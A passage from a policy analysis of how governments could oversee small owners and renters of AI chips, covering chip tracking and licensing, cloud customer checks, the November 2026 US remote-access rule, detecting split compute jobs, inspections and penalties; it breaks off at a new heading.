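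Supporters of the Chip Security Act describe it as a requirement to verify location, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version was looser. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), it did not force companies to add location tracking or a remote off-switch, and it allowed existing security practices to count. The text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of signals from the chip. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

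Rehman objects that inspectors should come unannounced, because an owner who expects them has time to move chips. This seems sound, but random visits would require more inspectors than BIS has. For small sites, checking signals from the chips would be cheaper than sending inspectors.

The chip industry disputes whether such signals are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. Its decision to require foreign neoclouds to use its own tracking software is stronger evidence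 that tracking is possible, at least when the chips' owner cooperates.

The quoted text covers chips that are exported or that change hands within a foreign country, so an American student or laboratory would have no new duty, but a university in Malaysia might have one even if it bought a used server from a neighbour.

### Chips that need a permit

Tracking leaves the owner free to use a chip. Offline licensing would make the chip itself refuse to work without a valid permit. It is "offline" because the owner can deliver the permit as a file, so the chip needs no internet connection. One design works as follows:

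1. The chip generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensing body.
2. The licensing body signs a permit that contains this number and an allowance of operations.
3. The chip checks the signature. The random number stops the owner from using an old permit twice.
4. The chip subtracts each operation from the allowance and stops when nothing is left.

An allowance of 10²¹ FLOP would last one H100 about 29 days at 40% of its top speed. Sixteen chips with that allowance each could perform 1.6 × 10²² FLOP in the same time, more than the draft treaty would allow for training without approval. But the counter records only the number of operations, so a laboratory that spent the month running an existing model would use up as much allowance as one that trained a new model. The licensing body would have to refuse both laboratories, trust both or ask what each was doing.

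Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a version with 10,000 small security blocks spread across each chip. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use only about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. But nobody has shown a working prototype, and Ansari rates chips that count their own operations as needing further research. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

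Even with the shorter total of five and a half years, the compute needed for a given model would fall about 420-fold before the system was widespread if better algorithms kept cutting it threefold a year. Licensed chips would also share the market with all the unlicensed ones sold earlier.

Manufacturers can't add new circuits to chips they have already made. H100s have counters that record their operations, and a manufacturer could try to turn these into a meter. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined owner, because engineers designed the counters for finding faults. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful and think governments could retrofit chips within one or two years if they already knew where the chips were. Governments don't know the location of most of the chips that would concern a regulator of small users.

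A late permit could halt a university's training run. If governments extended the system to gaming cards, millions of people would need permission to keep using cards they had already bought, and a fault at the licensing body could disable all those cards at once.

### Chips that connect only to approved partners

A fixed set is a group of chips that can exchange data at full speed only with each other. The maker would register the chips when it assembled the set, and their links to chips outside the set would be slow. Buyers could still use a single server for research, but they could not combine a hundred servers into one fast cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues include fixed sets in their plan for stopping dangerous training runs, but they acknowledge that some of the plan's mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that need hardware changes.

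Limiting a chip's fast connections to a fixed set of other chips would have little effect on most home users, who have only one card. Nvidia already removed its fast chip-to-chip connection from its gaming cards in 2022. A university would need the maker's approval each time it added a chip to a cluster or replaced a failed one. Second-hand chips would lose much of their value if nobody could add them to another set. The restriction presumably couldn't cover existing chips, because it has to be part of the hardware to be secure.

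Past export rules partly tested the effect of slower links. After the United States restricted chips with fast connections in 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 that exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Engineers can therefore work around a moderate limit, but a fixed set would cut speeds much further, so the idea might still work.

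Low-communication training threatens fixed sets more directly. The Covenant-72B run could probably have gone ahead unchanged if each participant's chips had been a fixed set, because the participants exchanged their updates over the internet. Fixed sets would have been a stronger control in 2022 than they would be now.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to restrict one use of mass-market chips. In 2021 miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many gaming cards that gamers struggled to find any. In February Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, while still running games normally. It later sold limited versions of several other cards, along with a separate line of processors for miners.

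New cards with the limiter were less attractive to miners, but gaming cards stayed scarce and expensive for the rest of the year. Miners found ways round the limiter, and Nvidia once disabled it by accident in a software release. It applied only to new cards, so miners could keep using the ones they had. Nvidia dropped it in 2022, after Ethereum had stopped using mining.

A limit on AI training would be harder to design than the limit on Ethereum mining. Ethereum miners all ran the same well-known calculation, whereas AI developers use many methods and change them often. Modern games also run small AI models to sharpen the picture, so a card could not simply block all AI calculations. Miners looked for ways around their limit because they lost money when their cards slowed down, and people who wanted to train a forbidden model might try at least as hard.

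Software can sometimes recognise AI training. Ansari reports classifiers that identified it with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power use and memory traffic. Those tests took place in data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against users who try to disguise their work. Errors would also matter more on home computers, where almost all the activity is harmless. If a limiter wrongly flagged 5% of ten million gaming computers, it would slow down half a million people's graphics cards.

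## Checking customers who rent compute

Small users who rent chips are easier to govern than those who own them, because a provider can cut off a renter's access. The provider also already measures how much each customer uses for billing. One provider may have thousands of small customers, so a regulator could start with a few dozen companies instead of thousands of offices and homes.

### What providers could do for a regulator

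*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and seven co-authors, describes four roles for compute providers:

- A securer protects the models and data that customers keep on its machines, for example against theft.
- A record keeper stores information about who its customers are and how much compute they use, and gives it to the authorities when the law requires.
- A verifier checks whether what customers say about their work is true.
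- An enforcer limits or cuts off customers who break the rules.

Providers already do much of the securing and record keeping. Verification is harder, because they generally promise not to look at customers' code or data. Cutting off a customer is technically simple but depends on good records. A provider that doesn't know who is behind an account can close the account, but can't tell whether the same person has another.

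In 2023, Janet Egan and Heim proposed a remedy in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a provider to establish who its customer is, and some also require it to establish what the customer will do. Banks have made such checks for decades. Under the proposal, the US government and the industry would agree on a compute threshold and revise it over time. Providers would keep records, identify customers above the threshold and report any who seemed high-risk. The government would also need staff to run the scheme, and other countries would have to adopt similar rules.

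Egan and Heim thought that checking customers who rent compute had an advantage over controlling chip sales. A provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and suspend access at any time, whereas a government can't easily take back an exported chip. They wanted a threshold high enough to leave out developers who were not working on frontier AI, so their scheme would not have covered small users.

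In January 2024, BIS, the US export-control bureau, proposed a much broader rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and record details such as name, address, means of payment and IP address. The rule had no minimum account size and covered even free trials. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained very large models that could help with cyberattacks. Providers can't know which customers are foreign without asking, so in practice they would have had to ask everyone.

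BIS had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025, and no final version is known to have followed. President Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the duty to report AI training. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021. American providers therefore appear to have no general federal duty to verify who rents from them, apart from what sanctions and export law require.

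### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The US remote-access rule of November 2026 applies more narrowly, to customers from particular countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Under the rule, a restricted company is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

A supplier needs a licence only if it knows that a data centre gives, or will give, these companies access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS decides each application on its merits. If a data centre starts to provide such access after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator needs a licence. WilmerHale points out that this applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips.

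The limit is 757 whole H100 chips or roughly 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The count includes chips in "linked data centres", which are separate sites that share resources as a single pool. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a digital link is enough, so splitting a pool of chips among several buildings does not avoid the limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to keep the chips that serve restricted companies separate from the rest.

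It is less clear whose use counts towards the total. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote of access for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another, while WilmerHale describes the count as the access that companies within the rule's scope receive. Suppose a data centre rents 80 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese start-ups. The data centre is over the limit if all 800 chips are counted together, but far below it if the limit applies to each customer separately.

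The checks on customers cover far more people than the licence requirement does. A supplier must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether any of them are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by someone in a listed country. No minimum size applies, so a data centre may have to ask this of a customer who rents a single chip. Holland & Knight reads "control" as broader than ownership. A Singaporean start-up with mostly local shareholders might still count as restricted if a Chinese company made its decisions.

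A supplier may also need a licence if a customer from an unrestricted country trains a model for a Chinese company, as though the Chinese company had rented the chips itself. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that suppliers and operators may have to learn about their customers' customers, but warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information.

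Lawyers disagree about what happens if a data centre won't answer a supplier's questions. WilmerHale and Holland & Knight read the rule to mean that the supplier is then presumed to know of a prohibited use. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), silence is a "red flag" that the supplier must resolve before it ships. The second reading would be better for small data centres with poor records, because a supplier could resolve its doubts with other evidence.

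No licence is needed if the data centre provides the compute only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show a customer. The system must only rank, filter or suggest, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. According to ChinaTalk, this exemption could greatly weaken the rule. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a popular short-video platform, probably ByteDance. The export-control analyst Chris McGuire warned that the exemption could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through" if BIS interprets it broadly.

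Data centres that already served restricted companies on a significant scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS has not said exactly which prohibition these licences would lift, or defined "significant" for this purpose, although BIS seems to have the 12 million TPP threshold in mind.

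The separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil affects small buyers more directly, because it applies whatever the chips are for. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt only if their supplier reports to BIS every month. BIS has also abolished the exception for small orders, so a Brazilian university that wanted one server with eight H100s would apparently have to wait for a licence.

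### Which renters the rule leaves alone

The licence requirement doesn't apply to most renters. A German or Indian company with no links to a listed country can rent as much compute as it can afford. The rule restricts certain nationalities, and its threshold is a poor guide to how much compute BIS would consider dangerous in anyone else's hands.

For restricted companies, 757 H100s is still a useful amount. They would fill 94 eight-chip servers, each able to run a leading open-weight model. In 90 days, they could complete a training run almost four times the size of Covenant-72B's. BIS also counts access at unconnected data centres separately, so a company's total could exceed the limit for any one of them.

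However, an older rule may apply to some of these customers. Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" that is restricted. BIS now says that this phrase includes a restricted company that rents more than half of a data centre's compute, however small the data centre is. If a Chinese company rents 60 of the 100 H100s at a small site, it uses less than a tenth of the 12 million TPP, but on BIS's reading the supplier needed a licence to send those chips. A small data centre could therefore break the older rule by accepting a customer that a large one could accept without a licence.

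### Disputes over the rule

BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside the export rules because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule without that law.

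BIS bases its case on the chips. American export law has long let the government attach conditions to how a buyer uses a product, and BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a new transfer. That argument seems fairly strong when a supplier is about to ship new chips. It is weaker when a foreign operator accepts another customer for chips it already owns, because only the recipient of the results changes. BIS's support for the bill will also help anyone who challenges the rule in court, because it suggests the bureau thought it needed a new law.

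BIS's claim about the past is even more contentious. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but appeared to be free to rent them abroad, and that data centres were built in Southeast Asia to serve them. BIS now says much of this business has been illegal since 2023, and has asked companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past rentals "contestable".

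Statements from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) earlier in 2026 did little to warn these companies. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, dealt with exports to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators who followed the export rules to stop using their chips. A small operator without specialist lawyers could easily have concluded that its rentals were lawful.

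It is also unclear whether the rule covers data centres inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to data centres "wherever located" but also to "overseas" ones. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a control on data centres outside the country, and ChinaTalk agrees, though it expects BIS to clarify. This narrower reading fits the structure of export law, because licences apply to exports or to transfers within a foreign country, and a sale from one American company to another is neither. American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt.

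Enforcement will depend on BIS, which announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. According to ChinaTalk, BIS expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year. If that is right, the licensing will be manageable, and most of the work will be ownership checks that suppliers and data centres carry out and BIS rarely sees.

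ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute, and about a third of the compute they could use to train the most advanced models (roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents). In its model, each additional tenth of this rented compute that the rule blocks would set back China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The model covers only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, so it can't show what BIS gained by setting the threshold at 757 H100s instead of 2,000. The lower threshold may still be useful against companies that want to run models rather than train them.

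### Detecting work split between accounts

Any limit on rented compute gives customers a reason to split up their work and stay below the threshold. This is called compute structuring, a term borrowed from finance, where people divide large cash payments to avoid a reporting requirement.

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) argue that cloud providers could detect most compute structuring with data they largely have already. A provider knows which chips a customer ordered and for how long. To monitor its equipment, it also records electricity use, traffic between servers and traffic to and from the internet. Some providers measure how busy each chip and its memory are. The method does not need the customer's code, training data or settings, which providers don't collect.

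The method first sorts each job by three measurements: the total operations the rented chips could perform in theory, the operations per second, and the speed of the links between servers. If all three exceed their limits, the provider classes the job as training. If only one or two do, the job is "potentially training". If none do, the provider can ignore it. The provider also classes a job as training if the customer declares it to be.

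The provider then looks for jobs that might belong together:

1. It collects all of a customer's jobs that might be training within a given period.
2. It adds up the operations of jobs that ran one after another.
3. It adds up the operations of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. It repeats the sum for combinations of the two.
5. If any total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to reach it within a few years, an inspector looks at the customer.

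Seferis and Fist considered three cases without testing the method on real workloads: jobs that run one after another, jobs that run side by side, and jobs that a customer has disguised. They conclude that the method would catch consecutive jobs, because the total is the same however the customer divides the work. They argue that it would also catch disguised training, because a customer can add other activity to a job but can't remove the computation that training requires.

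These checks are weakest for jobs that run side by side. Ordinary training requires so much communication that a provider could hardly miss it. Seferis and Fist think that training with 500 times less communication would still stand out, since the exchanges are large and come at regular intervals. Their evidence on such training came from experiments with models of up to a billion parameters. The Covenant-72B run has since produced a model 72 times that size with heavily compressed updates, so its total traffic was much closer to what an ordinary customer might send. Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if developers could train parts of a model almost independently, and suggest that governments might then need security features in the chips themselves.

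The proposal also depends on cooperation between competitors. If a customer uses two providers, neither can calculate the customer's total use, so they would have to share data or report to a central body. Seferis and Fist suggest using customer codes instead of names to protect privacy. They describe this as technically easy but politically hard, because the United States, the EU and China would all have to take part. Providers would also need to assign the same code to the same customer, which requires each of them to verify the customer's identity. Seferis and Fist state that cloud providers must already do this, which is too optimistic for the United States, where the 2024 proposal would have introduced that duty.

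It also assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, which is reasonable for the largest runs. But small users can choose among dozens of newer cloud companies and many smaller sellers, and if a single provider refused to share its records, everyone's totals would be incomplete.

### What detection would mean for small tenants

Seferis and Fist designed their method for a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. To catch large runs that a customer has split up, they suggest tracking jobs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, a hundredth of the threshold. The table applies the same ratio to lower thresholds. Like their method, it counts what an H100 could do at full speed. It assumes a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, typical of online marketplaces in 2025.

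| Legal threshold | Track jobs from | Smallest rental to track | Customer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 H100s for 90 days | $560,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | 10²³ FLOP | 13 H100s for 90 days | $56,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban in MIRI's draft treaty) | 10²² FLOP | One H100 for 117 days | $5,600 |
| 10²² FLOP (approval in MIRI's draft treaty) | 10²⁰ FLOP | One H100 for 28 hours | $56 |

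At California's threshold, providers would track only customers who spend hundreds of thousands of dollars, but at the lowest threshold in the draft treaty, they would have to track a student who rented one chip for a weekend. They could use a higher ratio, but then a customer could avoid being tracked by dividing a run into fewer pieces than before.

False alarms would also become a bigger problem. Seferis and Fist would rather inspect some harmless jobs than miss a dangerous one, and they accept this because so few companies can afford frontier training. The same policy would be burdensome with tens of thousands of small tenants. Even the method's speed test would be strict at low thresholds. To prevent a 10²⁴ FLOP run from finishing within three years, a provider would have to flag anyone who used about eleven H100s continuously.

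The method can delay a large run but not prevent it. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish within 18 months, and regard a delay to three years or more as effectively safe because frontier models will have advanced by then. Such a delay is less reassuring for dangers that require only a fixed level of skill, because at the rate of algorithmic progress the paper cites, the compute needed to reach that level would fall 27-fold over the three years.

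Some risky work would not appear in these totals. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that removing the safeguards from an open-weight model can take little compute, and that their method would not detect it. They see this mainly as a concern about future models, because they consider present ones arguably safe.

### Telling training from inference

A regulator who wanted to restrict training but not inference would need providers to tell the two apart. Training on many chips usually keeps them busy for weeks, with constant traffic between them, while a chatbot's workload tends to rise and fall with its users and produces traffic to the outside world.

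Ansari's 95% accuracy figure for software that recognises training comes from data centres where nobody was trying to disguise their workloads. Seferis and Fist add that researchers have tested such tools on public collections of cloud workloads that are not representative of frontier training. Small tenants pose a further problem, because two weeks of fine-tuning on one server may have little in common with a frontier run and produces no traffic between servers to measure.

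An accuracy of 95% is also less impressive when few customers break the rules. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 100 are training models without a required permit, and its classifier correctly identifies 95% of each group. It would flag 95 offenders and 495 innocent customers, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. That might be good enough for deciding whom to ask for an explanation, but not for cutting anyone off automatically.

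The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, part of the training is inference, because the model must generate the attempts it learns from. A provider that hosted only this step could correctly classify the job as inference and not realize that it served training.

The US exemption for recommender systems requires an even finer distinction. A data centre would have to know whether a customer's chips were recommending videos or generating them. Meters might give some indication, but nobody appears to have shown that their readings are enough to distinguish the two. BIS will probably have to rely on contracts, customers' statements and occasional audits.

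### Small clouds and GPU marketplaces

Large cloud companies have compliance departments and long-term contracts with their biggest customers, but many small users rent elsewhere. Vast.ai runs an online marketplace where data centres and private owners offer graphics processors (GPUs) by the hour. Salad pays people for the use of their idle gaming computers. Akash, a peer-to-peer network, matches owners with renters through a blockchain and takes payment in cryptocurrency.

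Nobody seems to have published a systematic survey of the identity checks on compute rental services. As of 2025, an email address and a means of payment were typically enough for a small rental. A payment card is an indirect check, because a bank has identified the cardholder, but it doesn't show who the cardholder works for. Marketplaces have put more effort into checking the machines they list than into checking customers, since customers complain if a GPU is slow or keeps disconnecting.

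The cost of a duty to identify customers would depend mainly on the size of rental at which it began. Stripe, a payments company, introduced an automated check of identity documents in 2021 at $1.50 each. This would add little to most bills, but would take a noticeable share of the profit on a $10 rental. Tracing a company's ownership is more expensive. If a member of staff took an hour to do it, at $50, that would almost double the cost of the $56 rental in the last row of the table, but add less than 1% to the $5,600 rental in the row above.

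Checking only customers who spend above a threshold would spare casual customers most of the expense. But providers could not link small accounts to each other if they had never identified the people behind them. A possible compromise is to run a cheap automated check on everyone who rents data-centre chips and trace ownership only for those who spend above a certain amount. This would still end anonymous rental for many people who have done nothing wrong.

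The fixed costs of checking customers would burden small clouds most. A company that rented out 1,000 H100s at $2 an hour, and kept 70% of them in use, would earn about $12 million a year. One compliance officer at $100,000 a year would cost it 0.8% of its revenue. A company with 50 H100s would earn about $613,000, and the same officer would cost it 16% of its revenue. Regulators could reduce the difference by letting small clouds use a shared checking service, or by requiring marketplaces to check customers for all their sellers.

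The marketplace is also the natural choice to check customers because it handles the renter's account and payment. The owner of a rented gaming card controls the hardware but usually knows nothing about the renter, and could not realistically investigate who controls a foreign company before renting it out overnight. A peer-to-peer network may have no company that handles accounts and payments. A regulator could still approach the businesses that run the network's website or exchange its currency, but they may know little about who is using which chips.

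Recent chip trade suggests that customers will move when the rules differ between countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on exports to China, according to the National Law Review. Some of those chips may have been smuggled onwards, but Chinese customers rented many of them. ChinaTalk has now raised the possibility that Chinese laboratories will turn to data centres in Virginia.

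Those customers were spending billions of dollars, enough to justify new buildings in another country. Most small renters would have little reason to leave a provider over a check that took a few minutes. But those who left would include people who value their privacy and people with something to hide, so a check could lose much of its value even if very little business moved.

Unregulated providers would still need chips, and the November rule uses this dependence. A data centre that refuses to say how it checks its customers may find no supplier willing to sell to it. This pressure works best on providers that want the newest hardware. It has less effect on those content with the chips they already own, and very little on a marketplace for gaming cards, whose sellers buy their hardware in ordinary shops.

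## Finding unregistered users and enforcing the rules

Registries and customer checks only work on people who appear in somebody's records, so officials would have to search for anyone who owns chips and has told nobody. Most research on such searches concerns governments that suspect each other of running secret data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so that verification does not intrude on smaller ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* discusses a reporting system that would begin with large training runs for the same reason. MIRI's draft treaty, unusually, provides for a search for clusters only slightly larger than sixteen H100s.

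### What each search method can find

Satellites are the usual starting point for finding unregistered users. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect secret data centres and training runs. It describes infrared images as particularly promising, because chips give off a lot of heat, which is hard to mask. This heat is easier to hide in an office than at a large site, since two servers give off only about as much as a dozen electric heaters.

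Electricity records have a similar limit. The average American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or a mean of 1.2 kilowatts, so two servers with sixteen H100s between them draw about the same power at full load as 17 homes. A data centre with 700,000 H100s in similar servers would draw about 890 megawatts before cooling, almost 44,000 times as much as the two servers.

An electricity company could notice a house that used 17 times the average. The same consumption would be ordinary for a bakery or a workshop, and a house could also use that much for innocent reasons, such as electric heating or a heated pool. Wasil and colleagues warn that energy data may reveal only large violations.

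Purchase records can reveal smaller users. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks report large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare these reports with customs data. Half a million dollars spent on servers would stand out in a private person's account but not in a university's, and a second-hand gaming card, which costs a few hundred dollars, would not stand out in anyone's. Officials might also take a long time to reach a report about AI hardware, because American banks already file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year.

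Scher and colleagues rate the methods a government could use within its own borders. The table gives their ratings in H100-equivalents.

| Method | Very useful | Somewhat useful | No use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 or more | 1,000 | 100 or fewer |
| Electricity monitoring | Never | 10,000 or more | 1,000 or fewer |
| Sales records | 1,000 or more | 16 to 100 | 1 |
| Inspections | 100 or more | 16 | 1 |
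| Interviews and informants | 100 or more | 16 | 1 |
| Whistleblower programmes | Never | 16 or more | 1 |
| Black-market investigations | 16 to 100 | 1,000 | 1, or 10,000 or more |
| Undercover purchases and sales | 16 to 100 | Never | 1, or 1,000 or more |

The drafters based these ratings on their own judgement and don't report any tests, but the general pattern is believable. Officials can find large clusters by looking at buildings, but to find small ones they need information from people. Black-market investigations and undercover deals depend on somebody buying or selling, so they would miss an owner who bought two servers years ago and has no plans to sell them.

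Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could eventually check compliance largely on its own. One uses security features built into chips, and two use outside devices that record network traffic or physical signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies' work. Inspectors can only attach recording devices to servers that have already been found, and most existing chips lack features that would report a hidden cluster. For small unregistered users, that leaves the three layers that depend on people. Baker and colleagues think these could be ready soonest, but say that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

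### One small user or many small sites

Someone who secretly keeps 24 H100s may have no accomplices. A technician, a relative or a former business partner might know about the machines, or perhaps nobody does. The authorities might find out only through a purchase record or a police investigation after the owner uses a model to commit a crime. They would find out late, but one such cluster can do only a limited amount of training. On the treaty drafters' assumptions, it would need about 16 months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount at which training is banned.

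Many small sites that secretly train one model together could do far more, but they need more people. Suppose that *N* people know about a project and that each has a probability *p* of reporting it in a given year. The probability that nobody reports it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the probability that at least one person does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *p* is 1%, a project known to 20 people has an 18% chance of exposure within a year, and one known to 300 people has a 95% chance. Over five years, the chance for the 20-person project rises to 63%, because five years with 20 people carries the same risk as one year with 100.

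MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) applies this reasoning to the draft treaty. It estimates that a secret run large enough to matter would need tens of thousands of sites, and that technicians would have to visit each one. According to MIRI, the memory limit added in 2026 makes such a run nearly twice as expensive and requires five times as many sites. If staff numbers grew in proportion, a project with 100 people would need 500, and its yearly chance of exposure would rise from 63% to more than 99%. These estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from much smaller experiments. Staff numbers might also grow more slowly than the number of sites, because one technician could look after many of them.

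The formula assumes that each person decides independently, which is often false. Organisers choose people they trust, and those people tend to share the same beliefs and fear the same punishment. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a group of 300 is so loyal that nobody would report it, and a 20% chance that it is an ordinary group in which each member has a 5% chance of reporting. The average member's chance of reporting is still 1%, but the chance of exposure falls from 95% to 20%.

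State backing weakens the formula further. A government that runs a secret project can screen the staff, watch them and imprison anyone who talks. Wasil and colleagues point out that a determined state might physically prevent employees from contacting foreign inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial remedy. The insider argument therefore applies much more strongly to a private network than to a government with many small sites.

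An open volunteer network is even easier to detect because it has to recruit strangers. It can't select them for loyalty, and an investigator can join like anyone else. Some volunteers may not realise that the project is illegal, which makes them less likely to report it but also less likely to hide it.

### Proving what a small cluster was doing

An inspector who finds a site may still be unable to prove that its owner broke any rule. A lawful site with sixteen H100s might have exactly the same equipment as one site in a forbidden network. At either site, the inspector would see two servers, an internet connection and a model in training. MIRI acknowledges that if officials discovered a single site, its operators could deny doing anything prohibited.

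Network traffic is weak evidence by itself. Large encrypted transfers at regular intervals could be updates to a shared model, but they could also be backups or part of a lawful research project between universities. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare serial numbers with a declared inventory and read logs of what the chips have done. That would work for future chips with logs that owners can't alter, but inspectors couldn't rely on the logs of most machines in use today.

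The model on the servers may be more informative, at least where each site holds a full copy. If training that model would clearly have taken the owner's chips ten years, somebody else must have done most of the work. However, the owner may have downloaded an open-weight model and changed it. The evidence is much stronger if officials find the same unpublished model at another site. More sites therefore help the authorities, because more people could report the network and more machines could hold matching evidence.

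A court would also need to know what the owner intended, which is hard to show for volunteers who didn't know how large their network was. Prosecutors would probably do better to pursue the organisers, who chose the size of the run, than hundreds of people who each contributed one machine.

Governments could also change what they have to prove. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement on AI could make the refusal itself a violation. A national law could similarly require everyone in a joint training run to declare it. Officials would then have to prove only that two sites had worked together without declaring it, not the total size of the run. Refusal is weaker evidence against a private person than against a state, since many people would object to a stranger searching their computer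 even if they had nothing to hide.

### Choosing whom to inspect

Arms-control inspections are a poor model for small clusters because they cover so few sites. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year to count large weapons at declared bases. Chemical-weapons inspectors can make "challenge inspections" at short notice when one country suspects another of cheating. Both arrangements rely on governments to escort the inspectors, which isn't feasible across thousands of offices and homes.

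A regulator with few inspectors has to decide how many visits to make at random. Suppose 1% of the 44,000 small clusters in the earlier illustration break the rules, and inspectors can make 400 visits a year. Random visits would find about four offenders. If inspectors instead used all 400 visits to follow up tips and suspicious sales, and one lead in five was correct, they would find 80.

Random visits are still useful for estimating how common violations are. If 1% of registered owners break the rules, 300 random visits have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The number of visits needed is almost the same whether 4,000 or 44,000 owners are registered, so even a small agency could learn whether most registered owners comply. Random visits also put owners who never attract suspicion at some risk of being inspected. But officials can only pick random addresses from the register,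 which doesn't include unregistered users. They therefore need leads to find unregistered users and can use random visits mainly to check the honesty of registered ones.

Each visit is less useful when forbidden work is hard to prove. If a forbidden network has 300 sites and officials visit 1% of all small sites in the country each year, they have a 95% chance of visiting at least one of the 300 in a year. But if inspectors recognise the forbidden work only one time in ten, the chance of discovering the network falls to 26%. Training inspectors better might then help more than adding visits.

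### Penalties and the chance of being caught

Owners who weigh up costs and benefits will break a rule if they expect to gain more than they risk. If the gain is *G*, the chance of being caught is *p* and the fine is *F*, the fine deters them when

*p* × *F* > *G*, or *F* > *G* ÷ *p*.

Suppose a small company saves $40,000 a year by leaving its servers in the office instead of moving them to a monitored site. If it has a 2% chance of being caught each year, the fine must exceed $2 million to deter it, which is four times what sixteen H100s cost. If inspectors raise the chance to 20%, a fine of just over $200,000 is enough.

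Very large fines are a poor substitute for inspections. A company that can't pay a $2 million fine is no more afraid of a $20 million one, and a professor who forgot to register a new server would face ruin for a mistake. Criminologists also generally find that making punishment more certain deters people more than making it more severe. A sensible scale of penalties might start with a small charge for late paperwork, add confiscation for deliberate concealment, and reserve prison for people who knowingly organise a banned run. Penalties should also rise with the number of chips, because otherwise an owner who has already passed the limit would have no reason to stop adding more.

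Expected-cost calculations apply best to people who keep extra chips for profit or convenience, most of whom are not dangerous. A fine will hardly affect someone who wants a model to help with mass murder. Enforcement against such a person aims to reach the machines in time, which depends on detection, not the size of the penalty.

### Rewards for people who report violations

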